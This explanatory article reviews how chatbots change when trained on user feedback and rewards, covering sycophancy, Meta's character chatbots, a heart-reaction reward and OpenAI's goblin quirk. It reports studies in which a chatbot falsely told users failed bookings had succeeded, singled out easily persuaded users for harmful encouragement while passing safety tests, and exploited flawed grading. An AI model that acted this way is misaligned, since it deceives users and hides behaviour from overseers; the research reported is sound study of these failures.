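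They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person holds the mistaken belief. ChatGPT users do this when they click thumbs-up, so if the conjecture is right, their clicks are a riskier signal than the judgments of paid annotators. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. As a remedy, the group proposes subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief, set just high enough to stop agreement from growing. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training, and the group has only worked out the theory.

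### Many rounds with simulated users

OpenAI used the thumbs reward alongside other signals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied what can happen when a chatbot is trained on user feedback alone. In each round, a language model played the users and rated their conversations with the chatbot. The chatbot was then trained on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

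The chatbot was a small Llama 3 model whose developer had already trained it to be safe. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful habits that users wanted to indulge and endorsing extreme political opinions. When a booking failed, it often said the booking had succeeded, because the simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see that it had failed. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

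Not everyone rewards such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details, such as signs of being easily persuaded, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average trait score would barely change if a model began flattering 2% of users but stayed candid with the rest.

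Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data, which trains a model to prefer harmless answers. This didn't help much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that the safety examples came from other kinds of conversation, which the chatbot could distinguish from those with susceptible users. It learned to behave well in the safety examples, while the susceptible users went on rewarding harmful answers. Its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity sometimes improved while the harmful behaviour continued, so the added data also made the problem harder to notice.

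Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

The simulation is harsher than any known commercial system. It had nothing like OpenAI's primary reward to counteract user feedback, and the researchers concede that their simulated users don't represent people in general. Unlike Meta with its character chatbots, they didn't run the experiment with real users. But they needed only a small group of users who reward bad advice, which is much more plausible than a whole population that does.

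### Complaints about a colder GPT-5

Feedback can change a chatbot's manner without passing through a reward model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many people complained, some because they had lost a tool their work depended on and others, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts, because they missed a personality they had grown attached to. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By 12 August, GPT-4o was back for all paying users.

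Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and more familiar" because users had found it too reserved and professional. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new touches, and report no rise in sycophancy on internal tests. The notes define sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. This definition leaves out sincere-sounding agreement with a false belief, which Shapira and colleagues study.

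OpenAI didn't say whether it had retrained GPT-5 or only rewritten its instructions. New instructions can be enough to change a model's manner. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational by updating the system prompt, according to the release notes.

The protesters wanted to keep a familiar character, whereas the worry about user feedback is that it pulls a model toward a bland average. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, while 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from 381 accounts that had joined a protest, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a much larger study of the movement, classified about 10% of posts as mainly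 concerned with users' rights and the governance of AI, so the dispute wasn't only about manner.

These users were probably a small minority. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes people on the free plan, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among paying users would be higher. So few people would have had little influence on a reward model that pooled everyone's clicks. Yet OpenAI says that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It made GPT-5.1 Instant warmer by default and let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the warmth themselves. Altman had argued in August 2025, in a post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), that customisation was the real solution.

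Fortune (2026) reported that some users still found GPT-5.2 a poor substitute for GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. On 10 February, three days before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time to make its tone more measured.

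## Fifteen rounds of training on user feedback: Meta's character chatbots

Meta has published the longest series of updates that repeat the same kind of training. OpenAI has explained individual updates to ChatGPT, but each had its own aim, so they can't show the effects of repetition. In March 2026, Meta released a technical report on 15 versions of the model behind the character chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It developed these versions through a process called CharacterFlywheel. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by April 2025.

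Users of these apps can create a character by describing its personality, and the same model plays every character. Suppose one user creates a gloomy lighthouse keeper and another creates a serene yoga teacher. The model should follow each description, but it also has habits that neither user asked for, such as using emoji. Training could teach both characters to say "OMG" while also making the lighthouse keeper gloomier and the yoga teacher calmer.

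### One round of the process

Each round starts with conversations, which came from internal testers before the launch and from both testers and the public afterwards. Meta limits any one character to 3% of the data so that a few popular ones don't dominate. Annotators then rank alternative answers by how engaging they find them. They also mark answers that break a character's instructions, and rewrite some of them. Reward models learn to predict the rankings.

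The reward models help choose examples for SFT. For each prompt, a suitable model writes several answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score passes a threshold. Meta mixes these with examples of safe behaviour, web search and image generation, and with some of Llama 3.1's training examples. A small amount of DPO then fixes urgent problems with safety and style, while reinforcement learning against the reward models is the main way Meta makes the answers more engaging. Meta then compares the new version with the current one in a week-long A/B test, typically giving each 10% of traffic.

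The main reward therefore came from annotators, not users. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up. Their scores mostly matched those of the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better, but Meta considered these models too easy to exploit and used their scores only as an extra signal when choosing supervised fine-tuning examples.

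Meta's paper gives several reasons why clicks can be a poor training signal. Users tend to ignore a useful clarifying question and click on the concrete answer that comes later, so a reward based on clicks discourages the model from asking one. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and Meta connects this with the sycophancy that OpenAI's click reward had encouraged. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, also attract more clicks than others, so the click predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer.

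Users still influenced training in other ways. They wrote many of the prompts, and Meta used their behaviour in the A/B tests to see which changes had worked.

### What carries over from one version to the next

In the kettle example, a mild preference for plain answers nearly eliminated the jokes because each release became the reference for the next round. Meta's process seems to avoid the most direct form of this buildup. Training starts with SFT on Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that each version was trained from that model and not from the previous release.

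Habits could still pass from one version to the next through the data. The new SFT examples include high-scoring answers written by recent models, some of them larger models that Meta trained in the same way but never released. If the last version overused "mind blown" and the reward model still gave those answers high scores, the phrase would appear in the next version's examples. Meta didn't run a controlled comparison of restarting and continuing, so we can't tell how much drift the restarts prevented.

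Meta also has a commercial reason to keep using recent data. It trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more activity per active user.

During reinforcement learning, the reference is a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, which falls between a fixed reference and a full reset. Suppose the kettle model's reference moved a tenth of the way toward the current model, measured in log odds, each time training reached its optimum. After ten moves, the reference would joke in 13.6% of its answers and the model in 5.5%, the same as after one full reset and another round of training. This is only a rough guide because Meta averages the models' parameters, not their log odds, but it shows that an averaged reference slows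 drift without stopping it.

Another assumption in the kettle example was that people's preferences stay the same from round to round. The preferences in Meta's data probably changed, or at least the conversations did. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred answer 60.8% of the time in that month's live chats, but only 51.3% of the time in December's, barely better than guessing. After retraining on all data up to December, it picked the preferred answer 66.9% of the time in the December chats and 64.4% in the September ones. The new preferences were therefore compatible with the old ones but hard to predict from them, so fifteen rounds of training need not all push a model in the same direction.

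Disagreement between annotators also limits how far training pushes the model. Meta had three people judge the same pairs of answers. Training one reward model on the unanimous judgments raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but left it at 59.0% on a test set that used one annotator's verdict per pair. The reward model had learned the tastes that annotators share, so it would give little reward or punishment to a joke that half of them enjoy.

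### Engagement, and the failure of V12

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user took part, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who took part at all. Meta also recorded a reward-model win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's for the same prompt. The table shows all three measures for the eight versions released after the launch.

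| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

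Meta counts seven of the eight as improvements. Seven did improve on each measure, but the exception was V8 for breadth and V12 for depth. Five of the seven gains on each measure were statistically significant.

Some of the gains came from image features rather than the characters' manner. V9 could draw pictures on request, and when Meta tested that feature alone, it measured a 1.7% gain in breadth, as large as V9's whole improvement. V10 could also send pictures unprompted, which Meta calls the main reason for V10's gain.

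V12 was the clear failure, because active users engaged less with it even though the reward model rated it higher than any other version. Meta attributes this to overfitting, saying that training had pushed V12 toward answers unlike those annotators had judged, and that the reward model overrated them. In response, Meta capped the win rate at 65% and aimed for 60%.

The ceiling is hard to justify from the table, because V11 and V14 both exceeded it on user traffic and were two of the most successful releases. Meta says that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but its figure for V14 is 68.1%. V12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, since the next largest gap is V14's 11 points. Meta now also treats a large gap as a warning. That rule fits the data better, although both rules are based on a single failure.

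A later study of a deployed AI assistant at Meta shows that a raw engagement score can be badly wrong. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then compared its predictions with live experiments. In 31 of 113 comparisons, the raw score predicted a gain where there was a significant loss, or the reverse. A version that combined several signals and was calibrated on past experiments never made this error. But Li and colleagues used their score to choose which candidates to test. If a company trained a model to maximise the score, the model might learn to exploit it as V12 did.

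### Truer characters and a cheerier voice

The model became much better at playing the characters users had described. Staff and outside experts held mildly adversarial conversations with each version, and an AI judge checked for instruction violations, such as the wrong tone or a missing personality trait. The violation rate fell from 26.6% for V2 to 5.8% by V8, with a brief rise at V5. On a broader set of conversations, it fell from about 27% to 16% over the whole series.

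Most of the steeper fall happened before the launch in July 2024, since V7 was already at 7.5%. Meta had tested V2, V3 and V4 on members of the public by then, but only in small A/B tests, so public feedback is unlikely to explain the fall. The annotators' work is a better explanation. They were marking violations and rewriting the offending answers, so training rewarded the model for staying in character and it got better at doing so.

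Some of the improvement may also have come from regaining abilities that earlier versions had lost. Meta reports that the model's score on IFEval, a test of requests with checkable conditions, rose from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V7. Llama 3 70B had scored 87.5% without any of this training, so the early versions had apparently become worse at following such requests. But IFEval doesn't test personality, and character violations may have changed differently over the same versions.

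Meanwhile, the style shared by all the characters changed. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share of preachy answers fell from about 25% to under 18%. Few users will object to less preaching, but the added cheerfulness is a more doubtful improvement because it suits some characters, such as the yoga teacher, better than others, such as the lighthouse keeper.

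These averages show a shift in tone but don't show that the characters became more alike. If we sort answers into positive and not positive, the entropy fell only from 0.99 bits at 45% positive to 0.97 bits at 60%, so the answers were almost as varied as before. The rise could mean that every character became slightly more cheerful, or that some became much more cheerful while others stayed gloomy.

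### Emoji, "OMG" and the attempt to control them

Stock phrases are better evidence of a shared voice. Meta found that the model overused "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Meta built a filter that removed such phrases from the SFT examples and reinforcement learning prompts, which reduced their use in users' conversations by 60%.

Meta also looks for unwanted habits before they spread, by comparing how often a feature such as emoji appears in preferred and rejected answers, and in the SFT candidates it keeps and discards. If emoji appeared in 30% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, training would probably increase them. Checking the model after each stage (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) then shows which one is responsible. The same method would flag dry humour if annotators liked it, so someone still has to decide whether a habit is a flaw or part of the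 character.

Meta says emoji use spiked in V11 and V12, and it then changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. The size of the spike is unclear. In Meta's full table of results, emoji appear in 27.8% of V1's answers but only 15.9% of V11's and 16.7% of V12's, perhaps because those results came from different prompts.

One experiment suggests that a habit can spread without any direct reward. Meta removed all emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, so using emoji couldn't directly raise the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concludes that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may still have given higher scores to the exuberant wording that tends to accompany emoji. In either case, removing a habit from the text being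 scored isn't enough to stop it from spreading, and Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

### Playing each part well, but within a narrow range

Meta reports no measure of variety across characters, so its results don't show whether the characters became more alike. Its judge checks each character only against that character's description. The lighthouse keeper and the yoga teacher could both pass while sharing most of their jokes, opinions and turns of phrase. Most of the measures of tone also depend on an AI judge, and Meta was evaluating its own product.

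Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, made the kind of comparison missing here, though not on Meta's production models. They asked eight models to play 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes, and to fill in a 44-question personality questionnaire. To measure fidelity, they checked how well the answers followed each person's assigned traits, with 1 meaning a perfect match in rank order. To measure variety, they drew a small neighbourhood around the answers of each of 2,058 real Americans and calculated the share of neighbourhoods that contained at least one simulated person, which they call coverage.

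| Model | Further training | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | SFT on characters | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| HER-32B | SFT on characters, then RL | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | SFT on characters | 0.80 | 0.16 |

In the Qwen models, fidelity hardly changed while coverage fell by about 40%. Judging one character at a time would have shown almost no difference. The Llama model got worse on both measures, and after training it chose the neutral middle option 83.7% of the time.

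Models with high fidelity can also exaggerate their characters' traits. In every model with a fidelity above 0.9, characters assigned a high level of a trait scored, on average, more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations "huge". A model can most easily show that its lighthouse keeper is gloomier than its yoga teacher by making the keeper despairing and the teacher blissful.

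The narrowing depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B barely varied its answers about personality but gave the widest range of answers of any model on moral questions. None of these models was trained on user feedback, so the results show only that improvement in playing individual characters can hide a loss of variety between characters.

### A reward for hearts

Meta did train directly on users' reactions in a separate project on its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can press on an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, a slightly stronger link than for thumbs-up clicks.

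They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
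| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

This experiment changed only one weight, so it isolates the effect of a user signal, unlike OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4o update. The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 10 answers in 10,000 getting a heart to about 13 for the most heavily trained version.

The training mostly changed the model's manner. Its answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but were about as long as before. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it could do little to improve the model's accuracy. The rate of unsafe answers in both versions trained on hearts rose slightly on a set of adversarial prompts, from 11.4% to about 12.8%.

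The trained versions also began to say goodbye more often, and asked about half as many follow-up questions, because saying goodbye was an easy way to get hearts. People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed only "ok" or gibberish. The version with a weight of 0.1 didn't do this, but it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

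Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts limited the problem. They suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a farewell would earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

Their model's manner became more noticeable after a single round, as ChatGPT's had with the GPT-4o update. Hearts are rare and cluster in emotional conversations, so a small share of exchanges can change how the model writes in the rest. The new manner therefore didn't reflect the taste of users in general. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle may get exclamation marks because other people liked them in messages about relationships.

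## A quirk that spread instead of fading: goblins in ChatGPT

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other small creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including "ovens are filthy little goblins". Some people enjoyed these metaphors. They became more common over several releases, even though repeated training is supposed to wear away this sort of quirk. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a single reward.

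### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look especially alarming.

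That first rise may have had several causes. OpenAI had also made GPT-5.1 Instant warmer and more conversational by default, and the company says the habit may have started before that release.

After GPT-5.4 came out, staff and users noticed ChatGPT mentioning goblins much more often. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to counter pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

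PC Gamer reports how much mentions changed in each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

OpenAI argues that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if the models had just picked up an internet trend. The Nerdy prompt explains some of the whimsy. But goblin mentions under Nerdy had risen about fortyfold between two models, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

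### What the reward favoured

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. Some contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half if the words had made no difference to the score.

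The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured goblins. The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playfulness it was meant to favour, since an answer that calls an oven a goblin is probably playful in other ways too. Replacing the goblins with ordinary nouns and scoring the same answers again would separate the two explanations. In both cases, training makes the whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin".

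Even a small preference could have had a large effect. Suppose 1% of Nerdy answers mention a goblin, those answers score 0.2 higher on average, and β, the penalty on drift, is 0.1. The formula used for the kettle jokes then multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises the share from 1% to about 7%.

### From one prompt to the others

The same formula predicts that, in the ideal case, the model would mention goblins more often under the Nerdy prompt and answer everyone else exactly as before. The formula gives the best mix of answers for each prompt separately, and OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

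A real model uses the same parameters in every conversation, and a system prompt is just part of its input text. When answers written under the Nerdy prompt score higher for mentioning goblins, training adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. Some of those parameters matter mainly when the prompt asks for nerdiness. Others help produce comparisons in any answer, so adjusting them also makes goblins more likely in conversations where mentioning them was never rewarded.

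OpenAI checked for this by tracking goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they went from 1% to 7% with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.07% without it. This is roughly what would happen if training had raised the log odds of mentioning a goblin by the same amount everywhere. The model would have learned to mention goblins more, whether or not it was asked to be nerdy.

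This is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that the habit transferred from one setting to another. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would make it stronger, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The figures from live use fit the explanation less well, because mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. Other training may have limited the increase under the default, or its instructions may have left less room for jokes. For most users, the increase was much smaller than the training measurements alone would suggest.

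### From one model to the next

OpenAI also proposes a way the habit could outlast the training run that produced it, much as Meta's stock phrases could have passed from one version to the next. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and developers reuse some of its answers as SFT examples. A model trained on those examples uses the tic more often from the start, and further rewards can reinforce it.

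Much of this loop is inference, but OpenAI did find many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

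The SFT examples are a plausible cause of that increase, but the faulty reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because the model's training began before OpenAI found the problem. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates the two effects. Experiments that train models on other models' answers can test the effect of such examples separately.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop didn't require any change to the model. If two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy answers, moving those users to a typical setting would remove about that many.

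To deal with the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. Without care, such a filter could also remove legitimate text, such as answers to questions about frogs. It may also miss the playful phrasing that surrounded the goblins. In Meta's experiment, emoji use more than doubled even though Meta had stripped the emoji from the answers before scoring them.

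These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them, or any other creature, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted by The Decoder. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction and restore the goblin references.

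### Goblins in small open models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

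That seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again with a specific one. The table averages the results for three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
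| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Without the earlier training, goblins hardly ever appeared under the other prompts. After it, training under a specific prompt raised the goblin rate under the other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If ChatGPT's default persona already had a slight goblin habit when OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward, that reward could also have made goblins more common outside the Nerdy persona.

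Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona influences its answers under every prompt, so the effects of training that changes this persona spread widely. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default pattern. Habits learned under prompts that moved it further tended to spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

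Their goblin models imitated examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward. In a separate experiment, the group used rewards to train Qwen on programming problems whose flawed grading let it pass without solving them. After training, Qwen exploited the flaw in about 50% of its answers under the training prompt and about 54% under a prompt that told it not to. So a habit that reinforcement learning rewards under one prompt can spread to other prompts.

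The group also found that penalising the model for departing from its original answers under the default prompt limits the spread. With this penalty, the Qwen model trained as a "helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in only 4.5% of answers under other prompts, while the rate under its training prompt rose slightly to 61%. A developer might use something similar to keep goblins in a Nerdy personality's answers without the habit spreading to other personalities.

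### Predicting how far a trait will spread

A developer would also like to know in advance how far a trait will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how traits spread between topics rather than between system prompts. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on answers that showed one trait in one domain. Some models learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others learned to be sycophantic about law or medicine. An AI judge then measured how often each model showed the trait in that domain and in others, such as cooking or finance.

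The two rates turned out to follow a simple relation:

probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ *a* + *b* × probit(rate in the training domain)

The probit function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose *a* is −0.5 and the slope *b* is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe advice in 50% of its medical answers would then do so in about 31% of its answers about home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 54%.

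Each pair of domains had its own line, which was mostly the same across models. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. For a few combinations of model and domain, they were worse than guessing that model's average.

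Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along its line. A developer who trained more gently would see less of the trait elsewhere, but mainly because the model had learned less of it. The choice of which layers to train, meaning the successive stages that process text, did change the slope. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

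A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. In comparisons between runs where the trait was about equally common in the training domain, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the trait's rate elsewhere by a median of only 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points when the model showed the trait in at least half of its answers in the training domain. Training the last layers therefore helps mainly when a model has learned the trait well.

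It made almost no difference for sycophancy, which was about as common in new domains as in the one where the model had learned it. That is discouraging for a developer who wants a model to be agreeable only in certain conversations. The study didn't include a verbal tic, which might behave like either trait or like neither. Its measurements of unsafe advice also depend heavily on the judging method. On one large set of answers, 25% were rated unsafe under the main method and 4% under an alternative, although both methods produced straight lines.

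### A reward for nerdiness

Some news coverage presented the goblins as a product of human feedback. An academic interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026) attributed them to users' reactions to the answers, and Mother Jones wrote that human evaluators had ranked playful responses highly. OpenAI mentions neither in its account and instead describes a reward it designed to encourage one optional style. People may have supplied some of the judgments behind that reward, but its purpose was to make answers nerdier, not to find out what most users like.

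The goblins are therefore a clear case of training that amplified a distinctive trait across releases because a reward favoured it, but they aren't evidence about the effects of user feedback. If ChatGPT's users had been rewarding answers directly, they might have encouraged the goblins or got rid of them. According to OpenAI, users' complaints about an overfamiliar chatbot led to the first count, and both users and staff noticed the later surge in GPT-5.4.

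## Experiments that follow one trait through repeated training

OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't separate the habit a reward created from the habit later models copied from earlier ones. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied copying and preference tuning in separate experiments. They gave open models a trait, trained them for many rounds on their predecessors' answers, and scored the trait after each round. In mathematics, an operation is "idempotent" if repeating it changes nothing further.

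### Seeding a trait and scoring it

The seven traits were superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, gloom about Nvidia's share price, and misalignment, which in the group's example meant reckless financial advice. To seed a trait, the group trained a model on a small set of examples that showed it. Some traits emerged abruptly as the number of examples increased. In the hopelessness runs, the score was just over 5 out of 100 with 14 examples, over 40 with 16, and over 80 with 18.

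After each round, the model answered 12 questions, such as how to make friends or when to give up. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. A run counted as amplification if

highest score from round 4 onward − score of the seeded model ≥ 15

If the seeded model scores 40, it passes by scoring at least 55 in any round from the fourth on, even if the trait fades again afterwards. A model seeded at 90 can never pass, because it would need a score of 105. The group chose a 15-point margin to stay above the noise in the AI judge's ratings.

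### Copying by imitation

The loop for SFT looks like this:

```
latest = train(original, seed examples)
repeat:
    examples = answers written by latest
    latest   = train(original, examples)
```

Every round trains a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text passes from one round to the next. Traits mostly held steady or faded under this procedure. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed about the same, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds.

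The results were erratic with only a few dozen answers per round. Superstition grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but it had almost vanished by round 6 with 26 seed examples.

The group then repeated a selection of runs that had shown growth. When they started from the same seeded model but used fresh randomness afterwards, the trait grew in 43 of 170 attempts. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 attempts, and the other traits grew in 7 of 110. When the group also seeded the model afresh, the trait grew in 1 of 170. That last figure probably exaggerates how fragile the effect is, because many of the newly seeded models hardly had the trait to begin with.

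Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for web text written by chatbots. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round, but held steady or faded with 50. If these results carry over to ChatGPT, recycled answers could have preserved the goblin references but probably wouldn't have made them more common without a reward.

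An earlier experiment on imitation did find steady growth. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They fed the articles back to the model in short blocks, joined its continuations into new articles, and trained the next generation on those. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles as right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35%, so nearly all of the added right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones.

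The direction of the change depended on the starting articles. When Wang and colleagues began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even though real articles made up 10% of each generation's training data. In the balanced experiment, the same precaution had brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by generation 10. The difference makes sense because real articles can correct a slant only if they don't share it.

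The way each group generated its training text may explain why their results differ. Wang and colleagues always took GPT-2's most likely continuation, while Roe and colleagues sampled answers at random. If a model would write a right-leaning sentence 55% of the time and a left-leaning one 45% of the time, always taking the likelier one leaves no left-leaning sentences for the next generation to learn from. Random sampling passes on a minority style at roughly its true rate. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the different results.

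### Continuing and restarting

For DPO, Roe and colleagues compared two loops that differ in one line:

```
latest = DPO(original, preferred = seed examples,
             rejected = answers written by original)
repeat:
    preferred = answers written by latest
    rejected  = answers written by original
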